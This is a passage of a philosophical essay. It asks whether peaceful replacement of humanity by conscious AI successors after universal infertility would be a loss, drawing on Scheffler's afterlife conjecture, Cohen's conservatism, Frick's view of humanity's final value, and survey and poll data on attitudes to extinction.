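Suppose a harmless condition leaves everyone infertile, but everyone alive can still expect a full life. Conscious machines already live good lives alongside us. They will look after the last humans kindly and then inherit everything, including the laboratories, libraries and churches. Scheffler doesn't go through particular activities in his footnote, so the verdicts below extend his method and aren't his own.

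**Cancer research** would keep its point for a while. Cancer mostly affects older people, and the population would be ageing, so a treatment twenty years away could still save many lives. Work that would take a century to pay off would lose most of its point, because machines don't get cancer. Successors make little difference here, except that someone who went into research to relieve suffering could work on whatever goes wrong with the successors instead.

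But this loss isn't good evidence that we need human heirs. Suppose instead that humanity survives and doctors make everyone immune to cancer by 2100. Any cancer research that would have taken longer would become just as pointless, and people would celebrate. Cancer research has a point only if there are bodies that get cancer. In the doomsday case, the loss of that point is terrible because of what happens to the patients. Any disaster in the infertile world must also lie in the absence of future people, not in what happens to the research.

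Mathematics would lose very little if AI successors replaced humanity. Scheffler wonders whether theoretical physicists would carry on as before if they knew that their audience would soon be gone, and the same question arises for a mathematician trying to prove a theorem about prime numbers. With successors around, she would still have an audience that could check her proof, teach it and use it to prove other theorems. They might find her theorem very easy, which could take the pleasure out of her work, but she would face that problem even if humans survived alongside brilliant machines. Only a mathematician who specifically wanted human beings to understand her theorem would lose what she was working for.

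**A religious or national tradition** is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what the successors do with it. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people create to preserve what they value beyond any one life or generation. A rabbi who teaches the Talmud wants future students to argue about it and live by it, and wouldn't be satisfied if machines stored a perfect copy that none of them cared about. If some of them studied it seriously and tried to live by it, he might feel that he had found students. Even then, some of the tradition might not survive. A fast means little to a being that never eats, and a community that traces its membership through birth would have to decide whether a machine could belong.

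A more direct test is to ask which of two futures a poet who writes in Icelandic would prefer. In one, humans survive but nobody can read Icelandic. In the other, there are no humans, but a community of successors speaks the language, argues about its grammar and writes new poems in it. She might reasonably think that her life's work had more of a future with the successors, but as a mother she might still prefer the future with humans.

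**Raising children** would still have a point in the infertile world for parents whose children had already been born. A child could grow up, fall in love and live to ninety, although she would never have children herself. In the doomsday case, a couple might decide against having a baby because the child would die within a month of their own deaths. The main loss in the infertile world would fall on people who wanted a baby and couldn't have one.

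Successors might make up for some of it. James describes people in her infertile world lavishing attention on dolls and pets, but a young conscious machine wouldn't be a doll. If it needed years of care and came to love the people who raised it, bringing it up could be much like adopting a child, and adoptive parents don't need a genetic connection. If it were built with an adult mind, it might become a friend, but it would never need a parent. Even in the best case, many people would want a human baby and grieve at not having one, though an impartial observer would count that grief too.

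### Which heirs the conjecture needs

For their work to keep its point, the rabbi and the poet need heirs who can receive it and do something with it. An example of Timmerman's suggests that it isn't enough for someone, somewhere, to go on valuing things. He imagines beings on a distant planet whose lives will be as good as ours, but who don't share our history or way of life. If humanity became infertile, it would be good to know that these beings were thriving, but it wouldn't give the rabbi or the poet any reason to carry on, because nothing they did could ever reach that planet.

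The conjecture doesn't show that those heirs must be human. Most of the activities that Scheffler expects to lose their value in an infertile world would lose it because nobody would be left to use, enjoy or continue them. Successors who inherited everything could do all three. Scheffler says that he would rather die early and let humanity survive than live longer as the only human being on Earth. His main reason is that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. But the last human in a world of flourishing successors could still have friends and play the cello with others.

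So the conjecture best supports the idea that we depend on heirs to our projects and traditions, whatever those heirs are made of. If the successors had no interest in anything we had done, the last humans might feel much as they would in James's novel. But as Altshuler suggests, they might feel the same way about human descendants who had no interest in it. The conjecture therefore can't explain why replacement by machines who love our music would be far worse than a human future in which everyone had forgotten it.

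An opponent of replacement can still say that humanity matters in its own right, as Scheffler believes. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers her a better starting point than the loss of projects. He thinks much of the meaning in our lives comes from our attachment to humanity's flourishing, and not from what we contribute to it. A retired bus driver of ninety with no unfinished work could have this attachment as strongly as any scientist. He could gladly hand his tools and recipes to a machine that would use them, but he couldn't transfer his attachment to humanity so easily, just as a widower doesn't stop missing his wife because he has made a new friend. This kind of attachment, which Scheffler discusses further in his 2018 book, would give the bus driver a reason to mourn humanity even if the successors carried on everything he had ever cared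 about doing.

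## Attachment to humanity and keeping what is valuable

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) thinks most of us already have four kinds of reason to want human generations to continue, which are reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. The retired bus driver who mourns humanity has a reason of love. All four come from people's existing attachments rather than from beneficence, the general aim of making lives go well, whoever lives them. They might therefore explain why someone rejects replacement by successors whose lives are as good as ours. Scheffler applies them to human descendants, and they give different results when the descendants are machines.

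### What the four reasons attach to

Our reasons of interest come from activities that depend on people surviving long after us, as the afterlife conjecture describes. Flourishing successors would mostly satisfy these reasons, just as they could be heirs to the rabbi and the poet. Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, counts sport among these activities, but sport would be harder for successors to continue. In a note about genetic enhancement, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace observes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend in some way on our biological limits, and might seem to lose their value if those limits changed too much. A four-minute mile is impressive because of what human legs and lungs are like, so a machine that ran a mile in twenty seconds wouldn't add to the history of running, even if it enjoyed the run.

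Reasons of valuation concern the many things besides humanity that we value and that would disappear with us. Scheffler's examples include beautiful singing, good jokes, family celebrations and acts of kindness. An empty world would contain none of these, but successors could keep most of them going. How much this would satisfy someone depends on what she values. A woman who loves choral music may love beautiful singing whoever produces it, or she may love the sound of human singers, who have to stop for breath.

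Reciprocity is a less obvious kind of reason, because future people can't do anything for us. Scheffler thinks we still depend on them, because much of what we do would be pointless without them, and they depend on us to leave them a habitable world. This mutual dependence would hold at least as well between people and AI successors. The successors would owe their existence to people, and if the last human generation left them its libraries and orchards, it would be relying on them to look after both. Reciprocity therefore doesn't favor human descendants over AI successors, and could even give people obligations to the successors.

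Some philosophers think we also owe something to people in the past. Fanciullo describes an argument by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that letting humanity end would wrong those who made grave sacrifices for the species' long-term future, because the sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and live well. A soldier who died in 1944 for his country's grandchildren wasn't thinking of AI successors. But he probably wanted those grandchildren to live as they chose, so it would be odd to honour him by telling them they had to have children.

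Of Scheffler's four reasons, love is the one that an opponent of replacement most needs, because it attaches to humanity itself and successors can't satisfy it. On his account, to love something is partly to be open to distress when it comes to harm. If a government floods a valley to make a reservoir and builds the villagers better houses on the hill, someone who loved the old village may come to like the new one and still grieve. The better houses don't make her grief mistaken, though they may make the reservoir worth building. Scheffler accepts that strong enough reasons of other kinds can outweigh our reasons to preserve what we value.

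### What we love when we love humanity

It isn't obvious what people love when they love humanity, since nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of it and many of the people they have met weren't easy to love. Wallace argues that they love humanity in an enriched sense, not just a biological one, as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. In this sense, an ordinary person who loves humanity loves a species that buries its dead, names its children after grandparents and argues about football.

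Wallace adds that reasons of love aren't reasons to be directly concerned about particular future people. This helps with a problem for accounts of partiality based on relationships, which is that loyalty to every living person gives no reason to want more people. Love for humanity does give one. Suppose a man loves the brass band that has played in his town since 1890. He wants it to recruit new cornet players because it will end otherwise, but he has no feelings about the particular children who might join. He needn't think that he is doing them a favour, or that they'd lose anything by playing hockey instead.

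The drawback is that someone who mourns humanity in this way can't claim to speak for anyone who has missed out, because the people who would have been born in 2300, for example, don't exist and have no complaint.

On the enriched view, humanity could also be lost while human beings survived. Finneron-Burns describes a case of Johann Frick's in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that any came before it. Frick says that the species survives in this case, but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. If he is right, loving humanity isn't a matter of wanting a certain kind of body to persist. This raises the question of whether machines could belong to an enriched humanity.

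Even if they couldn't, replacement might not destroy everything that Wallace thinks we love. He suggests that people may care that there are agents who engage with what is valuable, whatever their particular projects are, and he treats this concern as part of our attachment to humanity. Successors who wrote symphonies and kept their promises would be agents of that kind, so people who loved humanity partly for this reason would not lose everything they loved about it.

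### Greaves's defence of impartial reasons

In lectures he gave while working on the book, Scheffler said that theories about which populations are best underestimate our concern for future generations by leaving out most of our reasons for it, and misrepresent it as a general interest in the welfare of whoever comes later. He thinks we really want the chain of human generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish.

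The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, thinks the impartial account does not need such support. She starts from what she calls a fairly conservative estimate of ten quadrillion future people. If their welfare counts equally with ours, even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction is terrible. She reckons that an extra one-in-ten-million chance of imminent extinction is roughly as bad as an event that wipes out a tenth of the population throughout the next century.

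Scheffler complains that impartial accounts of this sort turn concern for the future into a moral duty and make sympathy the only motive for it. Greaves replies that neither follows. The impartial account is mainly about how much better the world will be if future people exist and live well. That gives us strong reasons to protect them, but the account doesn't have to say that we are obliged to. A utilitarian can also love humanity and take satisfaction in work that will help people after her death.

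Greaves then argues that Scheffler's reasons add less than he thinks. If his reasons of interest are reasons of self-interest, then a man who could save quadrillions of people would be acting largely because their existence makes his own cycle ride to work feel more worthwhile. Greaves finds that grotesque, and Scheffler denies that he means it. He says we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they already matter to us. But then, Greaves says, the reason is really one of love or valuation, or else the familiar utilitarian one. Her objection to reasons of love is that when Scheffler says we love humanity, he reports that we care about its future but doesn't explain why we should.

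Greaves suggests that future people come to matter to us because they do matter, we recognise this, and we are somewhat decent creatures. On this reading, love of humanity is a response to the impartial fact that future people matter, so it doesn't conflict with that fact.

An empty world would horrify both Scheffler and Greaves, but their views differ on replacement. If the bus driver loves humanity because he recognises the value of future lives, he ought to be reassured to hear that the successors' lives will be just as good. If he isn't, either his love has some other source or he is making a mistake. I think the first is much more likely. People don't usually love things in proportion to the good they contain, and we don't call a girl confused for refusing to trade her elderly dog for a healthier one.

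That defends Scheffler's description of what people feel, but it doesn't answer Greaves's question about why anyone should love humanity. Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species will always be partial in this way, because they'll come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Handfield also expects that impartial reasons will eventually favor hastening the end, leaving our descendants with a painful conflict between these and their partial reasons. That conflict would come sooner if better-off successors needed our resources.

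Scheffler explains why attachment favours what already exists by distinguishing between believing that a thing is valuable and valuing it. You can believe that thousands of antique rugs are valuable while valuing only the one that has been in your family for generations. Valuing that rug means being upset if moths get into it, and seeing reasons to look after it that you don't have for other rugs. Such attachment requires acquaintance, so you can't be attached to friends you haven't met or children you haven't conceived in the way you are attached to the ones you have. Scheffler concludes that a bias toward existing things comes with valuing anything, and that nobody can reject the bias as irrational without rejecting attachment too.

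This is a good defence, but it may not last. Nobody can be attached to conscious successors yet, because as far as we know there aren't any. If they arrive and live beside us for fifty years, people will get to know them, and some will love them. Scheffler's argument would then support keeping both humanity and its successors.

### Cohen on refusing a better substitute

In *Rescuing conservatism*, published after his death, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues more generally for a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was on the political left, and his conservatism concerns valuable things, not political parties.

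The bias rests mainly on a distinction between valuing a thing and valuing the value it carries. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose architects could build an even more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using its site. If all that matters is how much beauty there is in the world, they should go ahead. Most of us would refuse, because we value that particular pyramid, not just the beauty it adds to the world. Cohen calls this particular valuing. Personal valuing depends instead on a thing's relation to the person who values it, as with a grandfather's watch that no museum would want. Cohen also mentions, more briefly, a third idea, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

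Cohen applies both kinds of valuing to human beings. He thinks we have a reason to preserve them because they are creatures with a certain kind of value. A further reason is "that they are us". He doubts he would want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, even envy, because those traits are part of the mix that makes us the particular creatures we cherish. Shiller wants designers to leave out human flaws, so he would see that mix as something to improve on.

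Pugh and colleagues, writing about human enhancement, think Cohen gives people little reason to oppose it. Someone who takes a drug to live longer is improving a human being without replacing her. Successionists can't give that answer, because replacement is the clearest case of what Cohen objects to, in which one valuable thing is lost and another takes over its resources.

The people alive today will all be dead in 120 years or so, whether machines or great-grandchildren come after them. So if AI successors replaced us through a peaceful fall in births, we wouldn't lose any particular person whom we could otherwise have kept. The particular thing that would end is humanity, and Cohen's argument works only if we can value humanity as a particular thing. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers regard humanity as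 an appropriate object for this sort of conservatism. Wallace's account of what we love suggests why they might be right.

Cohen's bias has a limit, which Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, expresses as a formula. Let *x* be the value that the existing thing carries, *y* the value of its substitute, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets because we value it as a particular thing. Then we should accept the substitute only if

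*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

For example, if the old pyramid is worth 100 and its extra weight is 30, we should keep it when the new one would be worth 120 and knock it down when the new one would be worth 140. Cohen agrees that even in the second case it would be right to lament the old pyramid while celebrating the new one.

If human and successor futures had equal value, *y* − *x* would be zero, and we should prefer the human future. But replacement would be worse by exactly the extra weight, Δ(*x*), so it would be a catastrophe only if that weight were enormous. Cohen calls conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. He doesn't say how much value they should give up to keep humanity.

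Someone who wants to maximise value may not need the extra weight. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many cases like Cohen's can also be explained by a thing's history, which can make it valuable for its own sake. People built the Great Pyramid about 4,500 years ago, and no new pyramid could share that history. Humanity's history would likewise give it a value that new successors lacked. Unlike Cohen's bias, however, this is a value that successors could build up themselves, and their history would arguably begin with ours.

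### The reversal test

Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's conservatism may be no more than status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. They cite a test for this bias that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in a 2006 paper. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, we can ask her whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. If she says that would be bad too, she is claiming that human intelligence happens to be at the right level, and she should explain why. She may have a good explanation, such as the risks or costs of changing anything. If she doesn't, Bostrom and Ord think we have reason to suspect bias.

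Replacement doesn't raise or lower a quantity, so the test has to be adapted. Suppose machines evolved on Earth without our help and have lived good lives here for a million years. They discover how to create human beings, whose lives would be as good as their own, and some of them propose to stop building new machines and leave the planet to the humans. Should the machines do it?

Someone who objects to replacement because she thinks humans are a better kind of being has to say yes to replacing existing machines with humans. If she says no, she has probably been treating whatever exists as the best thing there could be. A follower of Cohen can consistently say no, because his principle is to keep the valuable things that already exist, which in this case are the machines. Pugh and colleagues note that Jacob Nebel argued in a 2015 paper that a bias toward the status quo can be rational if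 this kind of conservatism is correct.

The imagined case also separates Cohen's two reasons for preserving human beings. Particular valuing gives readers a reason to keep the machines, because they are the ones who exist. "They are us" gives human readers no such reason, and if it applies at all, it favours people. A reader who sides with the machines therefore has a conservative objection to replacement, while one who hopes people will replace them is relying on loyalty to her own kind.

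Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is going to damage people's brains, so doctors give everyone a therapy that raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Later the poison clears, and people will become cleverer than they were before unless somebody reverses the therapy. Hardly anyone would want to reverse it, which suggests that those who had opposed making people cleverer were just attached to the old level.

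In a similar story about replacement, a disease leaves everyone infertile, and successors inherit the Earth and live well on it for a thousand years. They then find a way to grow humans from frozen embryos, but there are only enough resources for one population, so the successors would have to die out to make room. I doubt many people would ask them to. But if human existence were so important that replacement was nearly as bad as an empty world, undoing the replacement should be worth almost any sacrifice. A conservative can again explain why we'd hesitate, since the successors are now the existing valuable thing. That explanation doesn't show that the thousand years after the humans died out were a catastrophe.

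### Whether the bias survives replacement

Bader argues that anything that replaces an existing thing will itself exist, and will then deserve the same extra weight. So we should dread the change beforehand but be glad, or at least indifferent, afterwards. Applied to humanity, Cohen's principle would imply that the last people should mourn their replacement and that their successors should find little to regret, although neither group would know anything the other didn't.

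A related problem arises if replacement is inevitable. Cohen says that by "existing" things he doesn't mean only those that exist now, and that future things can have the same claim on us. Bader takes this to cover whatever will exist no matter what we choose. If so, then when a substitute is certain to arrive, both it and the original get the extra weight, and particular value gives us no ground for regret. Bader adds that if the substitute's extra weight were greater, we should be grateful. This argument would favor Richard Sutton, who thinks that succession to AI is inevitable. If he were right, a conservative who opposed replacement would have to stop regretting it.

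That can't be the whole truth about loss, because we grieve for dying parents even when nobody could have prevented their deaths. But we grieve for a parent because of our relation to her. If we would still grieve for humanity after learning that its replacement was inevitable, our reason is probably personal too, and Cohen's "they are us" explains that grief better than the particular value of the species does.

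Bader thinks it was a mistake to treat the bias as an extra quantity of value. If a thing matters in its own right, he says, assigning it more value doesn't capture this. He prefers to say that existing valuable things have a status we have to respect. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, also looks for a better explanation and distinguishes three. We might have reason to preserve a thing because it exists, because of the attitudes we have or ought to have toward it, or because of how its destruction affects the thing itself. Nebel favours the last.

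Both suggestions are more natural when somebody destroys something. A vandal who slashes a painting fails to respect it, and the painting is affected. Nobody does anything like this in a peaceful replacement. Cohen does hold that conservatism sometimes requires us to preserve things and not merely to avoid damaging them, so a curator who lets a painting rot has failed even though he never touched it. But humanity differs from a painting because people would be both the thing preserved and the ones responsible for preserving it, and they can do so only if some of them have children. A principle of respect for valuable things may give us reason to be sorry if they don't, but it would need much more support to show that they had failed anyone.

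### Frick on humanity's final value

Love and personal valuing are forms of partiality, so they give someone who stands in no special relation to humanity no reason to want it to survive. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) offers a reason that doesn't depend on that relation. Frick thinks humanity has final value, and that wanting it to survive is the appropriate response to that value. He rejects the usual argument that we should keep humanity going to maximise the number of happy lives.

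The two arguments differ on whether numbers are all that matters. Finneron-Burns explains that if we only wanted more happy lives, it wouldn't matter whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out or lived in small generations over a million years. Frick thinks it does matter, because cherishing something is different from wanting more of it. We want the Great Sphinx to last without wanting a second one. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees grow. That is a fair correction, but Frick's main point still holds, because preserving humanity requires new people to replace those who die, not as many people as possible.

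Responding to this value isn't strictly partiality, since anyone could recognise the value. If Frick is right, the successors themselves would have a reason to keep a human population alive, and to be sorry if it died out. His view also avoids the comparison with racism, because it doesn't require anyone to favour humans for being their own kind.

Whether humanity's final value counts against replacement depends on why humanity has it. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick mentions our capacities for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. Flourishing successors would have all of these. If humanity is valuable only as an example of such capacities, little of final value would be lost by replacing it with another example.

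Frick can reply that we don't treat finally valuable things as interchangeable. Opera and jazz are both worth having for their own sake, and partly for similar reasons, but nobody thinks the survival of jazz would make it all right for opera to vanish. According to a note of Wallace's, Frick also includes our cultural traditions and parent-child relationships in what has value, so he doesn't identify humanity with a list of capacities. Successors might never be children, or might grow up in ways that don't involve parents, so a neutral observer could agree that something irreplaceable would be lost if they replaced us. But she would have to say the same about the successors' way of life if humans replaced them. Final value gives her a reason to want both kinds to survive, but no obvious reason to prefer ours when only one can.

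Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would end if machines took over, even if they could do everything we can. She also thinks anyone who holds this view must explain why it matters that human bodies do these things. One explanation she offers is Williams's, that it matters to us. If that is the best explanation available, then the appeal to final value depends on partiality after all.

Fanciullo raises a different objection, which applies to every view on which humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. Suppose that everyone in some future has a life just barely not worth living, and that these lives are then improved one at a time until all of them are just barely worth living. If humanity's existence adds any value, that value will probably outweigh the negative welfare at some point before overall welfare becomes positive. Continuing would then be better than extinction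 even though the lives, taken together, were bad. Fanciullo finds this implausible and thinks defenders can avoid it only by arbitrarily restricting when the added value counts.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants humanity to continue even in misery, but less so for an opponent of replacement, who would give up some welfare in a world where everyone's life would still be good. We wouldn't accuse a town of ignoring its residents' suffering if it kept its medieval library instead of building a swimming pool that would have made them slightly happier, though we might if the alternative were a hospital. Frick doesn't say which of these choices preserving humanity resembles, because he takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve it are or exactly what they require us to do.

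Frick also mentions in a note that not everything valuable for its own sake ought to last. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard had pointed out to him that we don't want a concert to go on indefinitely, and Frick suggests that we savour such things, whereas we cherish a painting or a language. He puts species among the things to cherish, since they can survive for a long time with adequate care. Most people would agree with him about humanity. But someone who thought of human history as a very long performance could value it as highly as Frick does, hope that it ended well, and be content for AI successors to follow.

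## What studies show about attachment to human survival

Philosophers who write about the end of humanity often appeal to what "we" would feel. Williams's example of the burning building and Scheffler's example of the infertile world both depend on claims about how people in general think, and psychologists can test those claims. Most people seem to care about human survival, but AI successors could largely satisfy many of the reasons they give.

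### How many people think extinction would be bad

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In one American sample (185 people), 69 per cent said it would be bad, as did 66 per cent of another (251) and 70 per cent of the Chinese sample (143). Fewer than one in ten in each sample thought it would be good. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, thought it would be neither. The samples were small and recruited online, but their results were close. Philosophers who say "we" are attached to human survival therefore leave out a sizeable minority, who seem unlikely to consider peaceful replacement a catastrophe.

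Most participants pictured extinction as a disaster that killed everyone and caused great suffering. On average, they thought a painless extinction would be less bad but still bad, so suffering wasn't their only concern. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that humanity would lose all its progress, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain. Peaceful replacement would involve no such pain, and successors could carry on much of the progress. The duty to future generations is harder to apply, because if people freely stop having children, there are no later humans to protect. Someone who gave all three reasons might be reassured by the prospect of flourishing successors, or might still object and realize she had another reason.

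How much people seem to care about extinction also depends on how the question is asked. In one of the American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When the other sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and said it would have to reach 30 per cent to deserve first place, which may explain the low ranking. But in a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues lowered that threshold by first asking participants about a threat to a city of a million, and the participants' priorities hardly changed.

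### The deaths of people and the end of the species

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people (lower than Parfit's figure, to make recovery believable), and one that kills everyone. The researchers then asked those who had ranked the outcomes in that order whether the step from no deaths to 80 per cent was worse than the step from 80 to 100 per cent. The first step is worse if extinction is terrible mainly because people die, and the second is worse if it is terrible mainly because humanity loses its future. In the second case, extinction is what the researchers call "uniquely bad".

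They ran the experiment with 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students, and gave different groups different versions of the story. The table shows how many of those who answered the second question thought extinction was uniquely bad.

| Version of the story | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
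| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| It kills people, and humanity has a utopian future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% |

People were nearly twice as likely to focus on the end of the species when the victims were zebras rather than humans. Schubert and colleagues explain this by sympathy. We feel so strongly for billions of human victims that we think mainly about their deaths, whereas we feel less for each zebra and notice that there won't be any more of them. The result suggests that when humans are in danger, most people think first about the individuals, which makes it harder to claim that ordinary concern about extinction is mainly love of humanity as a whole. It doesn't show that anyone would rather save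 zebras than humanity, since each participant compared two steps within one story.

The version about sterility comes closest to peaceful replacement, because nobody dies. Large majorities still ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, but most people in both countries thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent sterility was worse than the step from 80 per cent to everyone. Among Americans, the difference from the version with killing wasn't statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against attachment to the species than it seems, because mass sterility would still do immediate and terrible harm to couples who want children. A better test would describe a world in which people freely choose to have fewer children.

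The largest effect came from describing the future as wonderful. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). A successionist could argue that if extinction is so bad because it prevents a happy future, happy successors would make up for most of the loss.

The utopian story changes too many things at once to support him, though. In it, people will be much happier than they are today, but if everyone dies, no humans will ever live again and "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Successors could be happy and keep the knowledge and culture, but they couldn't bring back the humans. The answers don't show which of these losses mattered most to people.

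Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction and similar disasters their most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and went on to compare the steps, 86 per cent thought extinction uniquely bad. This need not reflect loyalty to humanity, since the usual arguments for this work, as the researchers describe them, are about how long the future could be and how good the lives in it could be. So some of the people most alarmed by extinction may be among the easiest to reassure with flourishing successors.

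Other people may be harder to reassure. When the researchers asked their first American sample whether adding a happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale. Someone who isn't sure that an extra happy human improves the world is unlikely to think a trillion happy machines would make up for losing humanity.

### Choosing between humans and animals

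These results don't show whether people favour humans for being human or for being clever and sensitive. Studies comparing how people treat humans and animals are more helpful. *Speciesism in everyday language* reviews evidence that people give more to causes that help humans, and prefer self-driving cars that swerve to save a person even if this kills a dog or a cat. People are also more reluctant to sacrifice one human to save several humans than to sacrifice one pig to save several pigs. This fits the zebra result, where people also focused on the individual when the victim was human and on the total when the victims were animals.

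*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports experiments meant to separate the effect of species from that of mental capacities. People gave humans stronger moral protection even when the animal had greater cognitive abilities than the human, and even when the human could no longer suffer. The paper concludes that people most likely give humans a higher status simply because they are human. This supports Williams's description of how people think, and it counts against the suggestion by Pugh and colleagues that we would lose interest in the people in the burning building if they were permanently unconscious. But the animals couldn't object or plan for the next century, and people might treat a conscious machine with both abilities more like a foreigner than like an animal.

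Young children have a much weaker preference for saving humans over animals than adults do. Wilks and colleagues (2021) gave children and adults dilemmas where they could save either humans or varying numbers of animals. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, American children aged five to nine were about as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans, whereas adults would save one human over a hundred pigs. Researchers in Poland have since replicated the finding.

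If we were born with loyalty to our species, we would expect to see more of it in six-year-olds. The finding suggests that people learn much of it as they grow up, but doesn't prove this, because some natural traits, such as beards, appear late. The change is also more complicated than a shift of concern from animals to people. *The developmental origins of moral concern* compared how much children of different ages cared about 24 things. Older children cared more about sick children and people in wheelchairs, but also about trees, and they cared less about cats and plates. Their concern for most of the other things didn't change reliably with age.

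Adults also have a motive for ranking animals low, because most of them eat animals. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes research in which adults play down the intelligence of farm animals and call their own ranking of animals natural. British children aged nine to eleven were less willing than adults to accept eating animals, and more likely to think of farm animals as pets. If some of the adult preference for humans is a way of feeling better about eating meat, that part tells us little about how people would treat machines, where that motive is absent.

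Williams can accept all of this. He describes a loyalty that people have, and they may have learned it as they learn a language. A learned attachment can be reasonable, as when someone comes to love the town she moved to at thirty. The evidence does complicate Jaquet's debunking argument, which traces the preference to an evolved tribalism. It also challenges the claim that species loyalty is natural and that nobody could be expected to give it up. If children learn where to draw the boundary, those who grow up with conscious machines as teachers and friends might learn to draw it somewhere else.

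### What polls about AI have asked

In 2026 several American polls asked about AI replacing people, but usually at work or in positions of power. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report a poll that gave US adults two statements about futures in which humans survive. Sixty-four per cent agreed that AI, "by replacing human beings in most tasks", will "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36 per cent preferred the statement that freedom from routine tasks would let people find greater purpose.

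One poll used a phrase that sounds closer to our question. In *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, 80 per cent preferred a statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 10 per cent preferred the alternative. But the first statement also called for privacy rights, protection for children and accountability for companies, while the alternative argued for fast progress and light regulation. Some voters could have chosen the first statement because they wanted more privacy.

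Polls about survival mostly measure fear. In the Quinnipiac University poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A person can fear being killed by AI without having any view about a future where humanity ends peacefully and conscious machines live on.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. Of those polled, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. These answers show that many people would reject a comfortable life under AI rule. But humans still exist in all of these futures, so respondents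 may be objecting to their own loss of control. The last generation in a peaceful replacement wouldn't face that loss if humans stayed in charge to the end.

Few polls tell people to assume that the machines are conscious, and this assumption may greatly affect their answers. In a June 2026 poll reported in The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77 per cent of registered voters said that people should always treat AI as a tool, and only 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which draws on surveys of 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023, asked specifically about AI that can feel, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. The two sources differ in the dates and wording of their questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to sentience. In the 2021 and 2023 surveys, 69 per cent also supported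 a ban on sentient AI. Some of these supporters may have wanted to protect humanity, and others may have wanted to protect the machines from mistreatment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, lists separating these two motives as a task for future research.

### A question that would isolate replacement

None of these surveys asks people to compare a human future with one in which humanity has ended peacefully and conscious, flourishing successors live on. The method that Schubert and colleagues used could be adapted to ask this. Participants would read about three futures:

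- **Humans continue.** People live good lives for another million years.
- **Successors continue.** Over several generations, people freely choose to have fewer children, and everyone lives a full life. After the last human dies, conscious machines live equally good lives, in equal numbers, for a million years.
- **Nobody continues.** People make the same choice and live equally full lives, but no minds of any kind come after them.

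After ranking the futures, participants would say whether the difference is greater between humans continuing and successors continuing, or between successors continuing and nobody continuing. Those who think replacement is nearly as bad as an empty world should choose the first difference. Those who mainly want the future to contain good lives should choose the second. The description of the futures should avoid the word "replace", which suggests somebody is pushing humans out.

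The researchers would also have to ask whether participants believed that the machines were conscious. Many people will read "conscious machines" and still picture a warehouse of computers, so their answers would be about a world without feeling. Another group could read the same story with kindly, intelligent animals in place of the machines. If people minded the machines much more than the animals, part of their objection would be to machines rather than to the loss of humanity. A further group could read that the successors have forgotten everything about us, and their answers would show how much people want heirs to their culture.

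If most people accepted that the machines were conscious and still thought the step from humans to successors was the greater one, that would be good evidence that attachment to humanity is strong and widely shared. It would also show that Williams and Scheffler were describing more than their own feelings.

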